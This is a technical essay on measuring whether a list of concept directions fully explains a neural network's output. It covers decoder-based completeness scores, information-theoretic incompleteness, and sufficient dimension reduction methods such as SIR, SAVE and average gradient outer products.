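Research on distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher", suggests that accuracy is a poor substitute for agreement, because the relation between the two varies from study to study. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students to copy teachers with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added artificial images to the training data, the students agreed with their teachers more often but became less accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students that agree more with their teacher also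 gain more accuracy from copying it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which studied language models on reasoning tasks, found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance.

The obvious fix is to compare the decoded answers with the model's own answers instead of the true labels. Even then, the two may agree often only because both are usually correct. Stanton and colleagues control for this by distilling a second student from an independently trained teacher and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher just as often. An analyst could similarly compare the decoded answers with those of a separately trained network of equal accuracy. If the decoded answers agree with both networks equally often, the concepts describe the task and reveal little about this particular model.

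### Weak decoders

The definition of the completeness score uses the best possible decoder. If the concept scores S are sufficient, this decoder could map each value of S to any one activation that has those scores, and the head would then give the model's own answer. The completeness score would therefore be at least 1, so a lower value would prove that the concepts are insufficient.

With a real decoder, a score below 1 doesn't prove that the list of concepts is incomplete, because the decoder may have failed to find the relation between the concept scores and the output. In the worked example, if the concept scores are A₁ and A₂, they determine F = A₁ + A₂²/2 exactly, so the list is complete. But a linear decoder predicts F no better from both scores than from A₁ alone, because A₂ is uncorrelated with its own square.

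Larger decoders do not reliably solve the problem. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, student networks had the same architecture as their teachers, so they could in principle have copied them perfectly. They reached over 99% agreement on simple images of digits, but agreement was far lower on CIFAR-100. Doubling the student's depth improved agreement by only two or three percentage points, and the main difficulty seemed to lie in training. A decoder's task is easier because it starts from concept scores only a few layers from the output, but the same training failure would make a complete list of concepts look incomplete. One of the NeurIPS reviews lists five choices on which the score depends: the decoder's architecture, the layer, the threshold, the number of concepts and the weights in the training objective.

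A useful check is to give the decoder more information and see whether it then succeeds. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) does this for models trained on bird photographs, including concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector and pass the vectors to the head along with any extra information they contain. A linear classifier recovered the model's full accuracy from the vectors but not from the concept scores. The paper concludes that the classifier probably didn't cause the failure and that the scores lacked information. This is reasonable evidence, though a linear classifier could succeed on the vectors and still miss a curved relation in the scores, as in the worked example. For ordinary bottleneck models, the paper notes that part of the gap may arise because the model learned its head and concepts together, whereas the classifier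 was trained later.

Vielhaben and colleagues define completeness as the share of a class's squared weights that lies within the named concepts. Computing this score requires only the model's parameters, not labels or a decoder. But the model must have a linear head, and the score ignores how inputs vary. Suppose F = A₁ + A₂, where the two coordinates are independent and have variances of 1 and 0.01. Naming only A₁ gives a score of 0.5, although A₁ accounts for 99% of the variance in the output.

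### Squared-error incompleteness

When the response is a number, we can measure what the concepts miss by the error of the best possible prediction from them. With squared error, the best prediction of F from S is the conditional mean E[F | S], so the incompleteness is

Δ = E[(F − E[F | S])²] = E[Var(F | S)]

This is zero exactly when the concept scores are sufficient for F. Dividing it by the total variance of F gives the unexplained share, which ranges from 0 to 1.

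In the worked example, the best prediction from A₁ is A₁ + 1/2, because A₂²/2 averages 1/2. We already know that the variance of F given A₁ is 0.5. A₁ itself contributes another 1, for a total of 1.5, so the unexplained share is

Δ / Var(F) = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

So the single named concept leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Naming only A₂² would leave two thirds.

Kůr and colleagues use the square root of Δ, minimized over all functions of the concept scores, not only those that decode the scores into an activation and apply the original head. This separates the information in the scores from the quality of one decoder. In their tests on ResNet-50, training new heads on the concept scores reduced the error of the original head by at most about 9%. Decoding back into activation space therefore seems to have added little error, though the new heads may not have been the best possible.

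Squared error depends on how the output is expressed. Classifiers usually compute a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a property of the input that isn't among the concepts shifts all the logits together, the squared error on the logits can be large even though the concepts are sufficient for the probabilities.

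### Incompleteness in bits

For probabilities, a more natural measure is the conditional mutual information between a sampled answer Y and the remainder R, given the concept scores S. We can write it as I(Y; A | S), because S and R together determine A.

We can calculate it by comparing probabilities. Let p(A) be the model's probabilities for activation A, and let p̄(S) be their average over all activations with the same concept scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

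KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p_y log₂(p_y / q_y)

It is zero if the two sets are equal and positive otherwise. By definition, the conditional mutual information is the average of log₂[P(Y | A, S) / P(Y | S)]. The numerator is the model's own probability p_Y(A), since A determines S, and the denominator is p̄_Y(S). Averaging over the sampled answer gives

I(Y; A | S) = E[KL(p(A) ‖ p̄(S))]

For example, the two activations from earlier share a concept score but have "yes" probabilities of 73% and 95%. If they are equally common and no other activations have this score, the average probability is 84%. The incompleteness is the mean divergence of the two probabilities from this average, about 0.07 bits.

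Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, arrived at the same quantity by studying how to compress a signal into a short code while keeping as much information as possible about something else, such as the words in a recording of speech. They derived KL divergence as the measure of what the code loses, rather than choosing it in advance. They also gave a lemma that the average p̄ is the single set of probabilities with the smallest expected divergence from the individual ones.

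As with the completeness score, the result depends on what the predictions are compared with. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which studies explanations based on removing input features, shows that scoring predictions against the true labels measures information about the labels if the predictions are the best possible given the remaining features. Scoring them against the model's full output measures the KL divergence between its full and partial predictions. Completeness requires the second comparison, which also has a practical advantage because an analyst who can run the head knows p(A) exactly for every input and does not have to estimate it from sampled answers.

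### What a decoder's error proves

Nobody knows the average p̄(S) for a real network, because computing it requires all the activations that share the same scores. A trained decoder supplies an approximation q(S). Its expected KL loss splits exactly into two parts:

E[KL(p(A) ‖ q(S))] = I(Y; A | S) + E[KL(p̄(S) ‖ q(S))]

The first part is the incompleteness of the concepts, and the second is the decoder's own error. To prove the identity, write

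log₂(p_y / q_y) = log₂(p_y / p̄_y) + log₂(p̄_y / q_y)

We multiply by p_y, sum over the answers y, and average. The first term gives the conditional mutual information. In the second term, the logarithm depends only on S, so averaging over activations with the same scores replaces p_y with p̄_y, and the term becomes the divergence of p̄ from q.

Because the decoder's own error cannot be negative, the expected loss of any decoder is an upper bound on the incompleteness. Suppose a decoder gives "yes" a probability of 70% for the two activations above. Its average loss is 0.15 bits, of which 0.07 is due to the missing concept and 0.08 to the decoder's own error. An analyst who knows only the average loss can still conclude that the incompleteness is at most 0.15 bits.

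The same identity holds for squared error. In the worked example, a decoder that predicts F by A₁ instead of A₁ + 1/2 has an expected squared error of 0.75, which is the incompleteness of 0.5 plus the decoder's own error of (1/2)² = 0.25. Bogdan, Kutek and Pietruska-Pałuba (2024), in *Bregman variation of semimartingales*, prove the identity for every Bregman divergence, a broad type of loss defined as the gap between a convex curve and its tangent line. Squared error and KL divergence are both examples. Their proof assumes very little about the size of the errors, and they credit Banerjee, Guo and Wang with the closest earlier result. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives a related exact formula that splits a trained predictor's expected loss further, into a systematic part and a part due to chance in its training.

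The expected loss is only an upper bound on incompleteness. A low loss shows that the concepts are nearly complete, but a high one never proves that they miss anything, because the decoder may be causing it. Training a second decoder helps a little. If its expected loss is 0.10 bits, the incompleteness is at most 0.10 bits, and the first decoder's own error was at least 0.05 bits. The bound applies to the expected loss over the whole input distribution, so a loss measured on a finite sample needs an added margin for sampling error.

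### Limiting the decoder on purpose

A limited decoder has the drawbacks described so far, but there is also an argument for choosing one deliberately. A concept score with many decimal places could encode a great deal about the activation in its later digits. A powerful enough decoder could recover the output from those digits, even though a person reading the explanation could not.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to make the same point. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt the messages, so in standard information theory they contain as much information as the plain text, even though they are useless to anyone with realistic computing resources.

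Xu and colleagues therefore specify a family V of allowed predictors, each of which turns the available information into probabilities for Y. The family must allow a predictor to ignore its input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss within the family:

H_V(Y | S) = min over f in V of E[−log f(S)(Y)]

The usable information is the reduction in this loss from seeing S:

I_V(S → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | S)

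If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the usable information is the variance that linear regression explains. A smaller family can only increase the remaining uncertainty, so by the decoder identity, restricting the decoder can only make the concepts look less complete.

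Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation. In the worked example, a linear predictor using the scores A₁ and A₂ explains 1.0 of the 1.5 units of variance. Adding A₂² as a third score raises this to 1.5, even though A₂² can be computed from A₂. This seems right for explanations, because a list that includes "distance of A₂ from zero" is easier to use than one that leaves the reader to discover that the sign of A₂ is irrelevant.

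Usable information is also easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, which is very difficult to estimate for large vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N samples, provided the family is not too complex, but the constants are large. For linear predictions of quantities with length at most 1, their formula guarantees an error below about 0.35 with 95% confidence from 10,000 samples, while the usable information itself cannot exceed 0.5.

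A conditional version measures how much usable information one input adds to another. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to check datasets for unwanted shortcuts. A list of concepts can be badly incomplete even when the activation adds no usable information to the concept scores. In the worked example with only A₁ named, a linear predictor does no better with the whole activation than with A₁, because it cannot use A₂. The activation therefore adds no usable information, yet A₁ leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Comparing the predictor's output with the model's actual output avoids this mistake, because it shows the error of 0.5.

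### How the verdict depends on the response

Even with a perfect decoder, the same concepts can look complete by one measure and badly incomplete by another. Suppose a group of photographs have the same concept scores, but half have dark corners, which are not one of the concepts. The table below shows three ways dark corners might change the probability of "melanoma" if "benign" is the only other answer. "Best agreement" is how often the best guess from the concept scores matches the model's top answer.

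| Probability without dark corners | Probability with dark corners | Best agreement | Squared-error incompleteness | Incompleteness in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.00000025 | 0.0005 |

In the familiar first case, the concepts are sufficient for the top answer but not for the probability. In the second case, the probabilities barely change but the top answer flips, so the best guess at it is right only half the time. Scores that are nearly sufficient for the probabilities may therefore be far from sufficient for the top answer, because a tiny error can change the top answer when the leading probabilities are almost equal.

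The third case matters most for rare outputs. Dark corners make the answer "melanoma" a thousand times more likely, yet the concepts score as almost perfect on all three measures. If the rare output were a language model's dangerous instruction instead of a diagnosis, an auditor would want to know about such an increase. One remedy is to use the logarithm of the probability as the response. The base-10 logarithm is −6 without dark corners and −3 with them, which gives a squared-error incompleteness of 2.25. Another remedy is to report the unexplained share, which is 100% within this group of photographs because the concept scores explain none of the variation in the probability.

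The completeness score has the same weakness with rare classes. Yeh and colleagues define a score for each class, using only the inputs with that true label, and the overall score is the average of these, weighted by class frequency. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the part of the score that depends on the concept is a sum of separate terms for the classes. With 50 equally common animal classes, an overall score of 0.9 could mean that 45 classes score 1 and five score 0. Reporting the score for each class would show which ones the concepts fail to explain.

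Neither remedy helps if the unnamed property is missing from the test data. If it occurs in one input in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of not containing it, and every measure computed on that sample will then be the same as if the property did not exist.

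## The smallest set of directions the output depends on

The completeness score and the measures of incompleteness start from a chosen list of concepts. An analyst can also start from the model and look for the directions in the activation that affect the output before naming any of them. Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, provides the definitions and methods for this search.

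### The central subspace

Take a few directions and write them as the columns of a matrix B. Then BᵀA is the list of inner products of these directions with the activation, or in other words their concept scores. The span of B is the set of all weighted sums of its columns. It is a dimension-reduction subspace if

Y ⊥ A | BᵀA

This is the earlier definition of sufficiency applied to linear scores. Only the span of the directions matters. For example, A₁ + A₂ and A₁ − A₂ contain the same information as A₁ and A₂.

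The whole activation space is always a dimension-reduction subspace, so the interesting one is the smallest. Ker-Chau Li posed the problem in 1991. R. Dennis Cook's answer was to take the part that all dimension-reduction subspaces have in common. If the scores along this shared part are still sufficient, it is the central subspace. The dimension of the central subspace is called the structural dimension. In the worked example, where F = A₁ + A₂²/2, the central subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, so the structural dimension is 2.

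If 5,000 photographs all have different scores on a direction, that direction alone spans a dimension-reduction subspace for this finite set. But the subspaces spanned by two different such directions share only the zero vector, and a score that is always zero gives no information about the output. The central subspace therefore has to be defined for the distribution the photographs were drawn from.

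The central subspace exists if the region where the data occur is convex and has full dimension (Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels, 2025, *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*). A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Full dimension is needed because, if two coordinates were always equal, either could replace the other.

For a continuous head, if two subspaces are both sufficient and the activations fill an open convex region, then the intersection of the subspaces is also sufficient. Within the region, moving an activation perpendicular to either subspace leaves the output g unchanged. If two activations a and a′ have the same projection onto the intersection, then a′ − a = u + w, where u is perpendicular to the first subspace and w is perpendicular to the second. We can therefore move from a to a′ in n steps, each adding u/n and then w/n.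 If n is large enough, this path stays close enough to the straight line from a to a′ to remain inside the region. No step changes the output, so g(a) = g(a′), as sufficiency of the intersection requires.

### What a complete list must contain

When the central subspace exists, a list of linear concepts is complete if and only if the span of its concept vectors contains the central subspace. If the scores are sufficient, the span of the concept vectors is a dimension-reduction subspace, so it contains the central subspace, which is the intersection of all such subspaces. Conversely, if the span contains the central subspace, the scores determine the activation's projection onto the central subspace, and nothing else about the activation affects the response.

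A complete list therefore needs at least as many linear concepts as the structural dimension. This number is easy to calculate at the last hidden layer of a classifier, where the head computes one logit per class, w_y · A + b_y. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the relevant directions are the differences between the class vectors w_y. With 50 kinds of animal, at most 49 of these differences are independent, and typically exactly 49 are, so no list of ten linear concepts can be complete for all the probabilities at that layer. With only "melanoma" and "benign", one direction is enough, but its score is the difference between the two logits, so it restates the output without explaining it.

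Earlier layers can have much larger central subspaces. At the cut in VGG-16 where A has 25,088 coordinates, the next layer computes 4,096 weighted sums of them, so the output depends on at most 4,096 directions. This bound requires no data, but it is far too weak to be useful.

Exact containment is also a strict requirement, because a small error in a vector can violate it with little effect on predictions. Suppose an analyst names A₂ correctly in the worked example, but the vector for A₁ tilts by 10° toward the irrelevant A₃. The span no longer contains the central subspace, so the list is incomplete, but the incompleteness is only sin²(10°) ≈ 0.03, or 2% of the variance of F.

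Different concepts can complete the same list, even though the central subspace is unique. If the list already contains A₁, the analyst can complete it by adding A₂, A₁ + A₂ or 5A₁ + A₂. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity when a second source of data is already available. In one of its examples, the lines spanned by the candidate directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) intersect only at zero, so there is no unique smallest addition.

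### Averages, probabilities and top answers

Sometimes only the average response matters. The central mean subspace is the smallest subspace for which

E[Y | A] = E[Y | BᵀA]

with the same proviso about existence. It always lies inside the central subspace but can be smaller. Suppose a model rates essays from 1 to 3 stars and samples its answer. At one end of some direction it always answers 2, and at the other end it answers 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average is 2 throughout, so the central mean subspace omits this direction, even though it completely changes how the model behaves. As Tang and Allen (2026) note in *RECAP*, directions that affect only the variance can be absent from the central mean subspace.

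For a deterministic output F, the central subspace and the central mean subspace are the same, because F is its own average. For a sampled answer Y, Nagler and colleagues restate a theorem that the central subspace is the span of the central mean subspaces of enough different functions of Y. If there are finitely many possible answers, one function per answer is enough. Each function equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of the answer.

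A third subspace is appropriate if only the top answer matters. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2025) describes Cook and Yin's central discriminant subspace, which preserves the most probable class. If dark corners raise the probability of melanoma but never change the top answer, their direction is in the central subspace but not in the central discriminant subspace.

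### Slicing the responses

Statisticians usually have a sample of inputs and responses and cannot inspect the function that connects them. Li's method, sliced inverse regression (SIR), reverses the usual regression by averaging the inputs that have similar responses. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, describe the steps, which for activations are:

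1. Shift and rescale the activations so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the result Z.
2. Sort the inputs by response and divide them into slices.
3. Average Z within each slice. Let m_s be the average in slice s and ρ_s the share of inputs in that slice.
4. Compute the matrix V = Σ ρ_s m_s m_sᵀ and its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the slice averages along it.
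5. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and convert them back to the original scale.

The method relies on the linearity condition. Let B now span the central subspace of the rescaled activations. The condition is that, for any other direction, the average score given BᵀZ is a linear function of BᵀZ. Normal distributions satisfy this, as do all elliptical distributions, whose contours are ellipsoids. To see why it helps, recall that once BᵀZ is known, the response carries no further information about Z. So

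E[Z | Y] = E[ E[Z | BᵀZ] | Y ]

Under the linearity condition, the inner average is the projection of Z onto the central subspace, so every slice average lies in that subspace.

Without the condition, SIR can select directions that don't affect the model's output. Suppose F = A₁, where A₁ is standard normal, and another coordinate equals A₁² − 1. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but both vary systematically with F. With thin slices, SIR gives both directions an eigenvalue of 1, although the head's output depends only on the first.

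Sources disagree about how serious this problem is. Ghojogh and colleagues argue that the linearity condition usually holds, because low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look normally distributed. Pautrel and Portier (2026) write in *Riemannian Stochastic Optimization for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* that the conditions behind such methods often fail in practice. The second view seems safer for activations, because the directions a trained classifier uses are not the typical projections that the first argument covers. Training tends to push the classes apart along these directions, which produces separate clusters instead of one bell curve.

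SIR fails on the worked example even though the example satisfies the linearity condition, since its coordinates are independent and normal. Replacing A₂ by −A₂ leaves F unchanged, so the positive and negative values of A₂ balance in every slice and average zero. A₃ also averages zero, because it is unrelated to F. Only A₁'s average differs between slices, so V has one positive eigenvalue, which is at least 2/3, and two zeros. An analyst relying on SIR would wrongly conclude that A₁ is a complete list, although it leaves a third of the variance unexplained. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence* (2026) notes that all methods that use only the average input for each response have this weakness.

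Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) looks at the variance within each slice instead. A direction unrelated to the response has variance 1 in every slice. SAVE therefore computes

M = Σ ρ_s (I − V_s)²

where I is the identity matrix and V_s is the covariance matrix of Z within slice s, and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the worked example, the variance of A₂ is about 0.4 among activations with F near −1 and about 3.4 among those with F near 3. SAVE therefore finds A₂ as well as A₁, and it correctly gives A₃ an eigenvalue of zero.

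In exchange, SAVE needs a second assumption, that the variance of Z given BᵀZ is constant. Together with linearity, this essentially requires Z to be normally distributed. Simulations in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Xu and Yu, 2025) illustrate both methods' weaknesses. In the first, the response was x₁⁴ plus noise, with 30 normally distributed inputs and 300 samples. The average error was 0.90 for SIR and 0.34 for SAVE, where 0 means exact recovery of the subspace. In another, with uniformly distributed inputs and three relevant directions, SAVE's error barely changed, from 1.73 with 200 samples to 1.68 with 1,000, while a neural network method's error fell from 0.64 to 0.08.

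### Searching for the best-predicting subspace

Kernel dimension reduction avoids assumptions about the shape of the input distribution. It tests candidate subspaces by how well they predict the response. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two points, and a suitable one lets the method consider a very wide range of smooth functions at once. Starting from a candidate B, the method does the following:

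1. Compute the scores BᵀA for all n inputs.
2. Build one n-by-n table K_B of similarities between these scores and another, K_Y, of similarities between the responses.
3. Calculate the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of K_Y(K_B + nεI)⁻¹, where ε is a small constant. A smaller value means that the scores leave less of the response unexplained.
4. Adjust B to reduce this value, and repeat.

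The method's theory covers the whole distribution of the response. The unexplained variation is smallest exactly when the rest of the activation is independent of the response given BᵀA. In the worked example, the method therefore finds both A₁ and A₂ if its kernel is rich enough. But if the kernel for the scores is their inner product, the method can use only linear functions of A₂ and misses it because of the same symmetry that makes SIR miss it. The search can also stop at a poor solution, and the tables grow with the square of the sample size.

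*FlowSDR* (2026) instead models the probability density of the response given BᵀA with a flexible neural network called a normalizing flow, and looks for the B that maximizes the average log-probability of the observed responses. This trains the directions and the decoder together. A perfect decoder would have no error of its own, so by the decoder identity the best B would be the one with the lowest incompleteness in bits.

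### Averaging the outer products of gradients

These methods were designed for people who cannot see the function they are studying. An analyst with access to a network can compute how fast the output changes in every direction at any activation. The average gradient outer product combines these gradients into a matrix:

M = E[∇g(A) ∇g(A)ᵀ]

For a direction v, vᵀMv is the average of (∇g(A) · v)². If it is zero, the slope along v is zero at almost every activation. When the head is smooth and the activations fill an open convex region, the output therefore never changes along v. The eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues then span exactly the central mean subspace, whether or not the activations are normally distributed.

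In the worked example, the gradient is (1, A₂, 0), so

∇g ∇gᵀ = [1, A₂, 0; A₂, A₂², 0; 0, 0, 0]

with semicolons separating the rows. Since A₂ averages 0 and A₂² averages 1, M is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 1, 0). The method finds both relevant directions and rules out A₃. The gradient on its own averages (1, 0, 0), which misses A₂ because the positive and negative slopes cancel. Squaring them prevents this, and also avoids the cancellation that can give a relevant concept a TCAV score of 0.5.

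Without access to the function, an analyst has to estimate each gradient from nearby data points. Pautrel and Portier explain that with many coordinates the neighborhoods become almost empty, and they develop a faster method that looks for neighbors within the reduced space. Their real datasets had between 11 and 128 coordinates. In a network, one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the exact gradient for an activation with 25,088 coordinates. The full matrix M would have about 629 million entries, but the analyst can find its leading eigenvectors from the list of gradients without storing the matrix.

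For sampled answers, the gradient of one number is not enough. The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row per answer, and the row for answer y is the gradient of its probability p_y. The corresponding average is

E[JᵀJ] = Σ_y E[∇p_y ∇p_yᵀ]

A direction has the value zero here only if moving along it changes none of the probabilities. So under the same conditions as before, this matrix recovers the central subspace, not just the central mean subspace. In the essay example, it detects the direction that spreads the ratings without changing their average.

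A language model may have 100,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and computing a gradient for each would be slow. Sampling an answer from the model and using the gradient of that answer's log-probability is faster. The average outer product is then E[Σ_y ∇p_y ∇p_yᵀ / p_y]. It is zero for the same directions as the ordinary average, but dividing by p_y gives more weight to rare answers, which have little effect on the ordinary average.

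The same matrix can check an existing list of concepts. Pautrel and Portier measure how far a subspace is from containing the relevant directions by

tr((I − P)M)

where P is the projection onto the subspace and tr is the trace. For a list of concepts, this is the average squared length of the part of the gradient that lies outside their span. In the worked example with only A₁ named, it is 1 out of a total of 2. This is not the share of variance left unexplained, which is 1/3, although with more assumptions about the activations one can turn gradients into error bounds.

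Gradients can miss a concept that works like a switch. Suppose A₁ always lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and the head outputs 0 in the first range and 1 in the second. The output rises only in the gap between the ranges, which contains no activations. Every observed gradient is therefore zero, and so is M, even though A₁ completely determines the output. SIR finds this direction easily because the average of A₁ differs greatly between the two slices. The gradient method fails because the activations do not fill a convex region. Concepts that are either clearly present or clearly absent could easily produce such gaps.

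### How many directions to keep

With real data, none of the estimated eigenvalues is exactly zero. A trained head may also depend very slightly on almost every direction, so the exact structural dimension can be large even though most directions hardly affect the output.

The classical approach tests whether the small eigenvalues could be due to chance. For SIR, Li's test starts at d = 0 and multiplies the sum of all eigenvalues after the first d by the sample size. If the result is too large, d increases by one and the test repeats. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* that the chosen d depends on the significance level, and that even unlimited data do not guarantee the right d. They instead use a criterion that rewards large eigenvalues and subtracts a penalty proportional to d(d + 1)/2.

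Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, choose the number of directions by predictive accuracy instead. Their method, predictive order determination, first ranks the directions and sets a maximum number, d_max. For each d from zero upward, it trains one predictor on the first d scores and another on all d_max, and compares their losses on held-out data. It stops at the first d for which the predictor trained on all d_max is not significantly better. With squared loss, the method estimates the dimension of the central mean subspace. For categorical answers, it estimates the dimension of the central subspace by using cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the observed answer).

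Comparing the scores at d with those at d_max, rather than at d + 1, helps in cases like parity, where prediction improves only when the last bit is added. A predictor that has all the bits and has learned to use them beats one that lacks even one, so the procedure would continue until it had included them all. This works only if d_max is at least the true dimension.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated response that depended on two directions in the space of ten inputs. With 200 samples and a significance level of 5%, it correctly rejected one direction as insufficient in 96% of runs, compared with 52% for an older eigenvalue test. Another test rejected one direction in every run, but it also wrongly rejected two. The new method wrongly rejected two directions in 6.8% of runs, slightly more than the intended 5%.

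The guarantee is that, in large samples, the significance level limits the chance of choosing too many directions, but a false claim of completeness comes from choosing too few. This happens whenever the test fails to detect an improvement. Yu and colleagues also bound the probability of this error, which shrinks as the sample grows. But the bound depends on how much the missing direction would improve prediction, which the analyst does not know. A direction that matters for only a few inputs may improve the average loss very little.

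The test is also difficult to use on networks because it relies on random variation in the loss of the best predictor. If the response is a deterministic output F and the directions are sufficient, the best predictor is always exactly right. Its loss is then always zero, and the formula for the test's distribution does not apply. Using a sampled answer as the response avoids this, but it adds noise to probabilities that the analyst could have computed exactly.

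### Dimension reduction inside networks

Xu and Yu ask whether networks find the relevant directions by themselves. They assume that the true response is f₀(B₀ᵀx) plus noise, so the average response depends on the input x only through d directions. They force the network to compute only d weighted sums of the inputs in its first layer, a restriction they call rank regularization. They prove that, if the rest of the network is large enough, the first layer of the network with the lowest expected squared error uses exactly the central mean subspace. As the sample grows, the subspace used by the first layer of the best-fitting network converges to the central mean subspace.

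The theorems assume that the correct d is known, that f₀ is reasonably smooth, and that any wrong subspace leaves some of f₀ unexplained. They are also about the network that minimizes the error, which training may not find. Xu and Yu propose a different loss for the full central subspace but leave its theory to future work.

Every later layer receives only the d weighted sums, so these sums are sufficient by construction to determine the network's output, just as concept scores are in a bottleneck model. The theorems do not provide human names for these directions, or show that an ordinary network, trained without the restriction, depends on only a few directions.

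The real-data experiment gives little reason to expect a small set of directions. Xu and Yu predicted temperatures in Seoul from 21 weather variables and used cross-validation to choose the number of directions. Their restricted network had a lower test error than an ordinary one (0.60 compared with 0.77), but it kept 19.6 directions on average. They see this as partial support for a hidden structure, though an explanation with 19 or 20 directions is barely shorter than one with 21.

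If W is the weight matrix of a layer in an ordinary fully connected network, WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose that, after training, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product of the rest of the network. They prove this for special training procedures and test it on 121 classification tasks, where the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

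This suggests that training strengthens the directions to which the output is most sensitive. But whether a set of concepts is complete also depends on the weak directions. A high correlation between two matrices mainly reflects their largest entries, so it provides little evidence about whether the small eigenvalues are zero.

The gradient matrix can still reveal an important property that nobody thought to list. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, with 90.8% accuracy. The matrix gave high values to pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips reduced accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. An analyst who proposed concepts for the color and shape of the lips would have missed most of what the network used.

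### Concept vectors from language models

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used these matrices to build a learning method, the recursive feature machine. It starts with M as the identity matrix and repeats two steps. First, it fits a predictor that measures the distance between two inputs x and z by √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), so M determines how much each direction counts. Second, it replaces M with the average gradient outer product of that predictor, which gives directions that help prediction more weight in the next round.

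Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models in *Aggregate and conquer*. For each concept, such as harmfulness, they label as few as 64 prompts by whether the concept is present and record the activations at each layer. A recursive feature machine learns to predict the labels from the activations, and the leading eigenvectors of its final M become the concept vectors. Another predictor combines the scores from all layers. Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, this method detected false statements on the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8% accuracy, while GPT-4o, judging the text directly, reached 65.2%. A simpler method that combined linear classifiers from all layers reached 93.5%, so most of the gain over GPT-4o on this benchmark came from using the activations, and the gradient matrix added very little.

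These vectors come from the gradients of the trained detector, not of the language model's own head, so they do not show what the model's output depends on. In the worked example, if people labeled an input as positive whenever A₃ was above zero, the recursive feature machine would find A₃ even though the head ignores it. Beaglehole and colleagues show that adding the vectors to the activations steers the model toward particular languages, styles or kinds of content, which is evidence that the vectors influence the output but does not test whether anything else does. To test completeness, the analyst would have to compute the gradients of the model's own answer probabilities and check how much of them lies outside the concepts' span.

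### Nonlinear reduction

So far the scores have been inner products. Allowing curved functions of the activation can shorten a list considerably. Wang and colleagues give the example

Y = X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄) + noise

Here a linear reduction needs four directions, but the single function X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄) is sufficient. In the worked example, F itself replaces the two directions A₁ and A₂.

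Tang and Li (2025), in *Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, handle both linear and nonlinear reduction with one network that has a narrow layer, the belt. The reduction is linear if the belt comes first and computes only weighted sums of the inputs, and nonlinear if it comes after several ordinary layers. To capture the whole distribution of the response Y, the network predicts many functions of Y at once, such as whether Y lies below each of a series of thresholds.

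If any function is allowed, the smallest reduction can be trivial. Tang and Li note that when only the average of a single number matters, that average is itself a sufficient score, so one dimension is always enough. For a deterministic network with one output, that score is the output, so the explanation contains only the model's own answer.

Wang and colleagues write that the greater generality reduces interpretability, and they propose a compromise. They first apply an increasing function to each coordinate, then look for linear directions among the transformed coordinates. Their example then needs two scores, X₁ + X₃³ + exp(X₄) and X₂. The first score still rises with X₃, so a reader can tell what each coordinate does. The method doesn't shorten the list in the worked example, because A₂² falls and then rises as A₂ increases.

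## Testing whether the unexplained part still matters

Even when a list of concepts is complete, a finite sample of inputs will show some relation between the output and the rest of the activation by chance. With a statistical test, an analyst can check whether the relation is stronger than chance would explain. The hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis, is that the concept scores are sufficient:

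Y ⊥ R | S

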